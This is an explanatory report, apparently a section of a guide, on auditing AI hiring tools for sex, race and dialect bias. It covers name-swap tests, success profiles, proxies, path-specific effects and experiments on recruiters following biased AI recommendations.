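5. Record which of the listed facts each summary includes, in what order, and with what praise or hedging.
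6. Compare the versions, allowing for the variation between reruns and between names from the same group.
7. Have recruiters read the summaries without knowing the candidate's group or the purpose of the test.

Suppose a summary describes the accountant as "an experienced accountant and a strong fit who may need time to readjust". Her nine years support "experienced". "Strong fit" is an opinion, which the auditor can check against the posting's requirements. The auditor marks the remark about readjusting as unsupported because nothing in her résumé backs it up, then checks whether it appears as often for a man with the same gap.

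Software can do much of this work, but the auditor should test it first. The auditor can run the software on the original résumés to see whether a name alone changes its output, as Rickman did with sentiment tools. The auditor can also delete a licence from some summaries and add a false qualification to others, then count how many of these errors the software finds. People should review a sample of the claims it flags, since most of the flags Nghiem and colleagues reviewed were false alarms.

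The prompt can change written text as well as scores. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays from biographies of men and women. With a neutral prompt, about 61% of sentences about men and 59% of sentences about women were agentic. With a deliberately biased prompt, the figures were 63% and 29%, though recruiters are unlikely to write such a blatant prompt.

Reruns matter because a model may include a fact in one summary and leave it out of the next. Suppose the tool mentions an employment gap in 70% of summaries under a woman's name and 50% under a man's. If an auditor compares one summary under each name, the two will differ on whether they mention the gap in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of comparisons. Two summaries under the man's name will also differ 50% of the time, and two under the woman's name 42% of the time. Summaries under the same name therefore differ 46%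 of the time on average, so a 20-point difference in how often the gap is mentioned raises the rate by only 4 points.

The auditor should therefore compare the mention rates directly. For a single résumé, it would take roughly 90 summaries of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference. Across many résumés, the differences can average out if a woman's name makes summaries mention the gap more often for some résumés and less often for others. The extra disagreement can't cancel out, because for each résumé it equals the square of the difference (0.2² = 0.04), which is never negative. Reporting both the average difference and the extra disagreement would reveal a consistent bias as well as effects that vary between résumés and are hidden by the average.

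Having recruiters read the summaries is the most expensive part of the test. Each recruiter should see only one version of a candidate, with the name and pronouns removed so that only the content and wording can influence the choice. Some recruiters should also get the full résumé, to test whether reading it makes up for omissions in the summary. If recruiters would interview 30% of candidates after reading one set of summaries and 25% after reading the other, the auditor needs about 1,250 readings of each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor could save money by using only the pairs of summaries that differ most, but the result would overstate the effect on a typical applicant.

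## Checks of historical success profiles and hiring data

All the tests described so far compare the outputs of a finished tool. An auditor can also examine the past employees whom the tool treats as good hires. If nearly all of them are men with unbroken careers, that is a warning, but it doesn't show how the tool will treat the accountant with the three-year gap.

### How past hires enter a tool

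The oldest route is through training labels. A developer marks some past candidates or employees as successes and trains a model to tell them from everyone else. One such model is Match Score, from the hiring software vendor Eightfold, which rates how well a candidate fits a job. Eightfold staff describe it in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025).

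A recruiter can use a language model without training it, by pasting the résumés of the firm's three best accountants into a prompt and asking for more people like them. According to Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024), LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant accepts requests such as "find me a candidate like Joe" and then analyses Joe's role, skills and experience.

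Other products have a dedicated field for such examples. *Calibration & Filters Best Practices* (dkreiger, 2024), a guide by an Eightfold community manager, tells recruiters to choose three to five "ideal candidates" for each position and to consider including current employees. It says these choices affect the match score more than any other setting.

Finally, a tool can learn from recruiters' feedback. A LinkedIn executive told SHRM that Hiring Assistant would continuously learn each recruiter's preferences. Nobody writes this kind of profile down, so an auditor has to reconstruct it from logs of which candidates the recruiter accepted and rejected.

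Some tools don't need data on past hires. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) describes one, Gem's AI Ranking, which scores résumés on criteria that the recruiter writes. However, the recruiter may well base those criteria on a favourite colleague.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known failure is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Amazon's engineers built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés spanned ten years and came mostly from men.

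By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure that other terms would not put women at a disadvantage. The models also gave higher scores to résumés with verbs that were more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to exclude.

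Dastin relies on five anonymous sources and does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, which an auditor would want to know. The bias could have come from the small number of women's résumés, from earlier decisions to reject women, or from both, and these problems need different remedies. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

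Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, concluded in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that when a tool looks for résumés that resemble its training data, it is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce.

### How pymetrics built its models

The game-based tool from pymetrics is better documented because the vendor let outside researchers read its code in 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the full process in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

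1. The employer picks high-performing employees in the role, typically 50 to 100, who play the games. They are the positive examples.
2. pymetrics draws a comparison group from its database of past players, chosen to resemble likely applicants. They are the negative examples.
3. A support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of points, learns to distinguish the groups from 64 features of their play.
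4. The model then scores a separate test group of more than 10,000 players who have stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. The impact ratio must exceed 0.8 whether the cut-off is the 50th or the 70th percentile.
5. If no model passes, pymetrics goes back to the employer to reconsider which employees should serve as examples.

Because of the second step, the model learns what distinguishes the firm's best people from people in general, not from weaker employees in the same job. A trait that all of the firm's employees share can therefore look like a mark of success.

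The researchers tried to get a biased model past the fairness test by manipulating the positive examples, as a client might by supplying employees from only one demographic group. They failed because the search either found no model that passed or found one that met the four-fifths rule despite the manipulated data. The software let a data scientist upload an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

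This is good evidence about a narrow question. The researchers agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the researchers' university, but it paid before seeing the findings, and the researchers kept the right to publish.

### Who is in the profile, and who put them there

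An auditor of the accounting firm would start by counting men and women. Suppose the firm employs 400 men and 200 women as accountants and has labelled 80 of the men and 20 of the women top performers. Women make up half of its applicants and half of the region's qualified accountants.

Women's share therefore falls from 50% of applicants to 33% of employees, and then to 20% of the profile. The first drop happened in hiring or because women left, and the second in the performance ratings. Comparing the profile with applicants alone would not separate the two drops. It could also miss a skewed applicant pool. If the firm advertised mainly through its employees' friends, and only a fifth of applicants were women, the profile would match the applicant pool but still not reflect the people who could do the job.

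Counting doesn't work for very small profiles. If suitable employees were half men and half women, and a manager picked ideal candidates from them at random, three picks would all be the same sex 25% of the time and five picks about 6%. An auditor therefore has to pool the choices made for many positions to see a pattern. The auditor also needs employees' demographic data, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues note some employers are unwilling to share because of privacy and consent concerns.

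The auditor next asks who decided that these 100 people were successful. The firm rated 20% of its men and 10% of its women as top performers. The men may have done better work, or managers may have given them more credit for the same work. The second would be label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. The auditor could compare the ratings with a measure that depends less on managers' opinions, such as how many corrections each accountant's month-end close needed. That comparison could also mislead if managers had given the women messier accounts.

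The label for success is often something other than job performance. Anzenberg and colleagues tested Match Score on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as successful if they had reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Match Score ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. These figures measure agreement with employers' past decisions, so if those employers had unfairly preferred men, a model with the same bias would have looked more accurate. The candidates also came from Eightfold's own audit data, so some employers may have seen the match score before deciding whom to interview, which would have inflated the agreement.

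### A hobby that predicts nothing

Suppose golf appears on the résumés of 40% of the firm's men and 10% of its women, and is unrelated to job performance. Of the 80 men and 20 women in the profile, 32 men and 2 women list it, or 34% of the total. In an applicant pool with equal numbers of men and women, only 25% do.

| Group | Men | Women | Share with the hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success profile | 80% | 20% | 34% |
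| Balanced applicant pool | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Profile after reweighting | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A model that compares the profile with the applicants will detect that golf is more common among successful people and may score golfers higher. Of every 100 applicants, 25 play golf, and 20 of those are men. If the tool has 50 places to fill, gives the first 25 to the golfers and fills the rest by lot, it will advance 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, even though the tool was not given the applicants' sex.

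Three checks can expose the problem. One is to remove names and other explicit markers, train a separate model to predict each person's group from what remains, and see how well it does. A common measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that uses golf alone scores 0.65, and a whole résumé usually contains many such clues.

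*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this check on anonymised résumés designed for Singapore. The 18 language models tested could infer ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. The languages listed were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. The researchers had added these markers themselves, so ordinary résumés may reveal less. Less obvious data can also contain clues to gender. In the pymetrics audit, between 19 and 30 of the 64 gameplay features differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test, although the training data contained no overt proxies such as postal codes.

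If nothing in the data helps to predict a person's group, a tool that uses only those data can't select groups at different rates, except by chance. Data that do help to predict group don't always lead to different rates, because the tool may ignore the revealing features. If the model used to make the predictions is weak, it may also miss clues that a large language model would detect.

The auditor can also check whether a feature predicts performance within each group. At this firm, 40% of the top-performing men play golf, and so do 40% of the other men. Among women, the figure is 10% for both top performers and others, so golf doesn't predict performance within either sex. Experience with month-end closes, by contrast, should be more common among top performers of both sexes. The check is weakest for women, the group that most needs it, because the profile includes only 20 women, two of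 whom play golf. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

The remaining check is to rebuild the profile so that men and women count equally. The auditor gives each man a weight of 0.625 and each woman a weight of 2.5, so that each sex adds up to 50. The hobby then appears in 25% of the profile, the same as in the applicant pool, and the tool has no reason to reward it. The auditor scores the same applicants against both profiles and looks at who moves. Reweighting has a cost, because a few people now count for a lot. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

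100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64

The new profile is about as noisy as one built from 64 equally weighted people.

### Skewed data can give a fair result, and balanced data an unfair one

The pymetrics audit is evidence against Goodman's "virtually guaranteed". Even with manipulated examples, a model could pass the four-fifths test, because the developer checked the results and searched for features that met the standard. Match Score's developers trained it on past hiring data, yet its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.774 for GPT-4o on the same résumés. Eightfold's staff ran that comparison, and since real applicants differ in their qualifications, the ratios alone can't show which model judged people more fairly. But they do show that a tool trained on past hiring decisions can select racial groups at nearly equal rates. Goodman's warning fits a tool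 that copies its examples without such safeguards, which seems to be roughly what Amazon built.

A balanced profile, however, does not guarantee fair results. Suppose the firm's managers rate women highly only if they have never taken a career break. All 20 women in the profile then have unbroken careers, and giving each a weight of 2.5 makes the managers' preference count for more. The accountant with the three-year gap does no better against the reweighted profile, and may do worse.

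A balanced test group also does not ensure fair results in use. Pymetrics said every model it deployed had passed the four-fifths test on such a group, but Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants in some positions. Applicants for a particular job may differ from the people in a general test group. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had raised this concern, and pymetrics' answer was to keep testing its models on real applicants after deployment.

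### People the employer never hired

Performance records exist only for people who got the job. If a firm has always turned away applicants with long career gaps, its data can't show whether they would have done well. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality in their data on 4 million applications, so they also could not tell whether the people the software repeatedly marked down would have been good at the jobs.

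The missing outcomes can also distort the existing records. Suppose the firm hires people with career gaps only when they are exceptional in every other respect. They will probably outperform their colleagues, and a gap will look like a good sign in the data. A pattern among employees, even one that holds for both men and women, may therefore not hold among applicants.

The only direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the tool marks down 900 of 1,000 applicants. The firm picks 100 of the 900 at random, interviews them without showing the interviewers the scores, and finds five it would hire. It can estimate that the tool passed over about 45 suitable people, though with a sample this small the true number could be from 15 to 100. Comparing men with women would take a much larger sample. An interviewer's verdict is also still an opinion, so ideally the firm would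 hire some of these people and see how they perform.

Without such a step, the gaps in the data can grow, because the tool's choices become the next round's examples. Kyra Wilson, who led the résumé-search study behind the 85.1% figure, told Fortune (2025) that this creates a "positive feedback loop", but added that nobody knows how bad it could get. Tools that learn from recruiters' feedback seem especially prone to this, since recruiters cannot approve candidates they never see.

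### Why an employer cannot inspect pretraining data

Before anyone gives a language model a success profile, it has already learned associations between people and jobs from its pretraining data, the text from which it first learned language. The developers of most commercial models don't release that text. Even if they did, an employer couldn't audit it like personnel records, because it has no columns for sex or job performance.

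Bone and colleagues studied Olmo, a family of open models for which the research institute AllenAI publishes versions saved at successive stages of training. They traced an increase in bias against older applicants to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good responses. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants for their skills and experience, so a developer couldn't leave it out without losing that improvement. An employer that uses a closed model can't repeat this analysis on it.

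Even knowing what was in the text might not show the direction of a model's racial bias. Gao and colleagues conclude from their test of fourteen models that the direction depends on which model an employer uses, when its developer trained it and how the employer prompts it.

The employer can test the effect of the three example résumés it adds to the prompt by running the same applicants through the tool with those examples, without them, and with equally strong examples from other groups. If a gap between men and women disappears without the examples, they contributed to it. If the gap remains, the cause lies elsewhere in the prompt, in the model, or in real differences between the applicants.

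### What vendors' audits examine

Published audits of matching products mostly look at scores. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) presents one of the largest. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the firm BABL AI audited them. The tests measured the share of candidates in each group who scored at or above the overall median. The lowest impact ratio was 0.962 for sex, 0.938 for race and 0.880 for the two combined.

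The figures for sex cover 23.8 million assessments, but Eightfold excluded another 75 million because it did not know the candidate's sex. For race, it excluded about 85% of the records. If people who decline to state their race differ from those who do, the reported ratios might not hold for all candidates.

The audit also pools employers, so it can't show how one manager's choice of ideal candidates affects scores. An earlier audit of the same product, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), lists users' calibration among the settings that can change a score, but it tested only the mix of settings that unknown users at many companies had chosen. Eightfold's public description of the model (2025) lists job descriptions and desired skills among the inputs but does not mention ideal candidates.

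Other vendors' audits have similar limits. Idiro Analytics (2026) audited a tool from Phenom using about 12.5 million applications that the vendor supplied. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* covers only the five job profiles with the most applications, so it leaves out the less common jobs where a profile may be based on very few people.

To test the profile itself, an auditor would keep the job and applicants the same and change only the ideal candidates, using five men, then five women with matching skills and experience, then various mixes of men and women. The auditor would also test groups that managers had actually chosen. Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. If the accountant gets a 4 against the five women and a 2.5 against the five men, and other women's scores shift the same way, the manager's choice of ideal candidates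 is affecting which applicants the recruiter sees first.

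## Proxies: what remains when names are swapped or removed

If an employer deletes names and pronouns from the accountant's résumé before the tool reads it, the résumé still shows her three-year gap, clubs, neighbourhood and writing style. Any of these could lower her score, either because it suggests that she is a woman or because the tool penalises something more common among women.

A name swap holds all of these fixed, so it measures only the direct effect of the name.

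### Three paths from group to score

Sex or race can affect a score along three paths:

- **Direct:** the tool reacts to the name or another explicit marker.
- **Through proxies:** group membership affects things like clubs, neighbourhood and phrasing, and the tool reacts to those.
- **Through qualifications:** the groups differ in something the job requires, such as experience, and the tool rewards it.

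A path-specific effect is the part of the gap between two groups that comes through one path. Suppose a tool scores accountants with this formula:

score = 50 + 1 for a man's name + 8 for an unbroken career + 2.5 × years of experience

Men average 78.2 points and women 68.2, a gap of 10 points, which breaks down like this:

| Feature | Men | Women | Points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
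| Man's name | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Unbroken career | 90% | 40% | 8 | 4 |
| Experience | 8 years | 6 years | 2.5 per year | 5 |

The gap is 1 point in a name-swap test and 10 points in the tool's records of real applicants. Both figures are correct. Deleting the names would reduce the gap among real applicants only to 9 points.

An auditor with both figures knows that 9 points come from something other than the name, but not what. The auditor can investigate by editing another feature. Adding a career break to a résumé without changing the years of experience lowers the score by 8 points. Men are 50 percentage points more likely to have an unbroken career, so this feature contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 of the 9 points. The multiplication works because this tool adds up points for each feature. It could fail for a language model, which might penalise a break more heavily when the applicant has little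 experience. The auditor also has to guess which features to edit.

### Résumés without names

In the test by Karvonen and Marks, a line about a college's alumni network was enough to shift decisions on résumés without names.

In a larger test of this, the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues used a nameless résumé written for each of 100 real job descriptions. The team made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. In comparisons with the original résumé, versions with markers of Chinese men did best in most of the 18 models, and those with Indian markers did worst. When the models were not asked to explain their choices, win rates for the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

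When the researchers removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's success at identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. An employer could therefore hide most of the ethnicity signal by deleting languages, but would lose useful information if some of its clients speak Mandarin. Although the researchers had excluded jobs that required a particular language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested when the stated language was the only difference.

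A language model can also add proxies when it writes a résumé. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, released in September 2026, researchers paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Each model tested wrote 1,200 résumés from these pairs. The researchers then deleted names and contact details and converted gendered job titles to a common form, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater".

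Next, they trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict the gender of the deleted name. They tested it on résumés from profiles left out of training, repeating the split 30 times. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
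| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The strongest clue to an applicant's gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. In men's résumés, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered word for a specialist, which the clean-up had changed to "Fach-mann/-frau". Few people would think to delete "Fachkraft" to hide an applicant's gender. Replacing both words with one term would remove this clue, but the researchers did not test how much the accuracy would fall.

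Being able to recover gender from a résumé's wording is not evidence of discrimination, because a screening tool may ignore that wording. It does mean that an auditor has to swap the name before the model writes anything. If the model has already written "Fachkraft" because the applicant is called Anna, changing Anna to Thomas in the finished résumé leaves the word in place.

### Wording and dialect

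Applicants' own wording can matter more than their names. In the salary test by Keita and colleagues, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Gendered descriptive words accounted for the rest.

Dialect produces a sharper contrast. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave twelve models, all now outdated, texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. Some texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then compared how strongly the models associated each dialect with different traits and occupations.

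The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive traits. Training on human feedback seemed to have improved the models' explicit statements without changing the associations that dialect triggered. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

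In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found a similar split in 19 newer models, including GPT-5. The models judged from a short text whether a person was hireable. Changing a White name to a Black one raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points on average. Rewriting the text in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

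The dialect figure comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, to which Törnberg systematically added features of the dialect. Few résumés are written that way, so the result is more relevant to chat interviews and written answers than to employment histories. An employer might also argue that a job requires standard written English, and that some of the penalty therefore reflects qualifications.

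Dialect bias may be worse when a tool ranks candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between paired ratings were larger when the models saw both versions together than when they rated each one separately. This effect was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Dialect bias also extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports bias in nearly every combination of model and trait tested.

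### Auditing for indirect influence

These experiments start with a proxy the researchers already suspect. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, developed a way to measure how much group membership influences a model's output through proxies, without naming the proxies in advance. Their motivating example was redlining, in which lenders left race out of a decision but used postal codes, which reveal much the same information in a segregated city.

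Their method, which they call obscuring, alters the data until the other features no longer reveal the group. For sex and a numerical feature such as experience, it works like this:

1. Rank the men by experience, and rank the women separately.
2. Give people at the same rank in the two groups the same value, midway between their original values. If the median woman has six years and the median man eight, both now have seven.
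3. Do the same for every other feature, with a different procedure for categories such as occupation.
4. Run the unchanged model on the altered data and measure how much less accurate it is.

The drop in accuracy measures how much the model relied on sex, directly or through other features. In one check, the researchers created three columns with the same information: a row number, twice that number and its negative. A decision tree used only the first column. A method that measures direct influence correctly found that the other two had none. Obscuring any of the three reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 53%, which showed that the other two columns carried the same information.

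The method works without access to the inside of the model, but it needs data in columns, and a résumé is mostly free text. It also alters features one at a time, so a combination of features could still reveal sex. More importantly for hiring, it removes differences in experience as well as hobbies. Applied to the accounting tool, it would erase the whole 10-point gap without showing how much came from qualifications.

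### PopResume

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to make that separation for language models. They needed résumés in which sex, race, names, places and qualifications correlate roughly as they do in the population. Real résumés rarely come with demographic data, and swapping names at random breaks these correlations.

The researchers began with employed people aged 18 to 44 in a 2023 Census Bureau survey, which supplied sex, race, age, state and education. They estimated experience from a long-running household survey and drew first names and surnames from government statistics. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, producing 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

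Language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 against a job description. Yu and colleagues treated education and experience as legitimate qualifications, and name and state as proxies. They then estimated what would happen to the average score if they changed one part at a time. For example, the qualification effect compares men's scores with the scores men would get if they had women's education and experience. The three effects add up to the total gap:

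total = direct + proxy + qualification

They ran 120 analyses, covering five jobs, two protected attributes (sex and race), three résumé formats and four models per format. In 53 of these, both the proxy and the qualification effects were significant. In six, the direct and indirect effects were each significant but cancelled out, leaving no significant total gap. These are some of their results for sex, with positive numbers favouring men:

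| Job and model | Total | Direct | Proxy | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 3.37 | −3.05 | 2.02 |
| Accountants, GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 2.22 | −2.63 | 1.59 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.08 | 5.25 | −6.21 | 2.03 |
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |

A selection record can miss a penalty like the one in the last row. Men and women got almost the same average score, but only because men's advantage in education and experience offset a penalty of about 1.7 points from other sources.

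The direct effects are hard to believe, however. Yu and colleagues report significant direct effects in 49 of the 80 analyses in which the résumés did not state sex or race and had no photo. They suggest that the models inferred the attribute from clues such as names and then used it. But they had classified names as proxies, so an effect that comes through a name is not direct. The rules that generated the résumés appear to give sex no other way to affect the text.

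The problem may be statistical, because separating the effect of being a man from the effect of having a man's name requires data on men with typically female names, and there are very few of them. The team also grouped first names, states and education levels into broad categories, so differences within a category could be counted as part of the direct effect. In the accountants' rows, large direct and proxy effects nearly cancel, as one would expect if the method could not tell them apart. Their sum is more believable: 0.3 points for Llama, −0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and −1.0 for Gemini. If these sums are right, most of men's advantage among accountants came through education and experience.

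A photo can directly reveal a candidate's gender to a model that reads images. For construction labourers, one such model, InternVL2-8B, favoured men by 0.1 points without photos and by 7.2 points with them. The photos were synthetic, so details other than gender may have contributed to the increase.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge they have not validated the method against a known bias. They suggest building models with a bias planted in a particular path and checking whether the estimates recover it. The accounting formula would be an easy first test, because the right answers are known to be 1, 4 and 5.

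### Who decides what counts as a qualification

Even a perfect estimate would depend on whether the auditor classifies each feature as legitimate or as a proxy. Yu and colleagues count all education as legitimate, but the Supreme Court rejected a high school requirement in *Griggs*. Yu and colleagues count the applicant's state as a proxy, but American states license nurses, so a hospital may have a good reason to consider it. They say that other divisions are possible and that the right one depends on the law and the context.

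The auditor also has to decide what causes what. Suppose each career break costs an accountant three years of experience. Women are 50 percentage points more likely to have had one, so breaks account for 1.5 of the two years by which men lead, worth 3.75 points. These points pass through both the break and experience, and auditors could reasonably assign them to either. The same 10-point gap then has at least three breakdowns:

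| Auditor's view | Name | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break is a proxy, but experience is legitimate whatever its cause | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A break is a proxy, and so is the experience lost to it | 1 | 7.75 | 1.25 |
| A break is itself relevant to the job | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If career breaks reduce experience, the middle row follows from the definitions in *PopResume*, which count every effect that passes through a proxy as a proxy effect. An employer defending the tool would prefer the bottom row.

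Some of the remaining difference in experience may also come from earlier discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes an example by the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas, in which a recruiter rates applicants and a manager sees the ratings before deciding whom to hire. A manager who treats equally rated applicants equally does not discriminate directly, but the process can still be discriminatory if the recruiter's ratings were biased. If other firms were slow to hire women as accountants, a tool that rewards years of experience passes that disadvantage on. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) argues that audits underestimate discrimination partly because they usually examine one episode, such as a single job search, and miss harm that builds up over time.

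One could object that an employer needs someone who can do the job now and can't be responsible for what every earlier employer did. This is a serious objection, and no test of the tool can settle it. But an auditor can publish the classification along with the result, show how the result changes under other reasonable classifications, and ask the employer for evidence that each supposed qualification predicts performance. A name swap avoids this dispute, since the name effect is 1 point in every row of the table, but it doesn't measure the other 9 points.

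## Experiments with people who see AI recommendations

A recruiter who sees a biased AI score may correct the bias, pass it on or add to it. Some laws rely on human review as a safeguard, which assumes that people usually correct the bias. Experiments in which people see AI advice test that assumption.

### Five résumés and three interviews

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment so far on how racially biased AI advice affects people's decisions. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and collected usable data from 528 of them.

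Participants read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two were White men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. A separate group of raters had judged the work histories of these four candidates to be about equally strong. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, which helped hide the purpose of the study and catch participants who weren't paying attention.

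Each participant did this four times, for jobs from a set of 16. Half of the 16 were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. The researchers dropped tasks in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate or a mistake had affected the recommendations, which left 1,526 tasks.

The researchers made the recommendations themselves instead of using a working AI model. Participants saw no recommendations in the first task. In the other three, which came in random order, they saw neutral advice (one candidate from each group), moderately biased advice or severely biased advice (both candidates from the same group). For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three embedding models had favoured White men in a simulated résumé search, and also reversed those rates.

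Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of tasks in which participants chose two White candidates.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 25% | 23% |
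| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 9% | 14% |

Results did not differ significantly between no advice and neutral advice. Under moderate bias, participants' choices stayed within about 6 percentage points of the rate at which the advice favoured White candidates. Their choices were clearly less biased than the advice only when the bias was severe, and even then the difference was small.

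The task without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could have influenced choices in the later tasks. These effects can't explain much, because the neutral task was mixed in with the biased ones, and participants still chose the two groups about equally in the neutral task.

### How much the 90% figure shows

The headline of Norton's (2026) article, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, overstates the findings. The participants came from an online panel and were not a sample of recruiters, and the 90% applies only to severe bias in well-paid jobs.

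The 90% figure is also a share of tasks, not of interview places. If participants choose two White candidates and one Black candidate in 90% of tasks, and the reverse in 10%, the two White candidates get an average of 1.9 places between them and the two Black candidates get 1.1. The selection rates are therefore 95% and 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. The same calculation for moderate bias gives 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are well below four-fifths, though their exact values depend on the rule that participants pick three people.

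The four qualified candidates were also equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the advice, and the tool never recommended the unqualified candidate. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can influence a choice between equally good candidates, but not that people would pass over a clearly better applicant on a tool's recommendation. However, applicants near a cut-off are often almost equally good.

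Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among those who took the test first, but the evidence for this is weak. For well-paid jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%, while for poorly paid jobs preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The results also combine all the tasks, including those without AI advice, so they don't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased tool.

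Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably show how much it affected them. For well-paid jobs, those who called the advice poor still favoured White candidates 44.6 percentage points less often when it was severely biased towards the other racial group than when they had no advice. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by about 4 points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped advice was easier to recognise as biased. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to rely on recruiters' claims that they ignore the tool.

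The study has other limits. Participants received a flat $8.65 and had no stake in who got the job. All the candidates were men. Most importantly for a tool that writes summaries, the study tested recommendations rather than summaries. Participants could disregard the recommendations and judge the résumés themselves, but a recruiter who reads only a summary can't do that.

### Recruiters who resist or correct the advice

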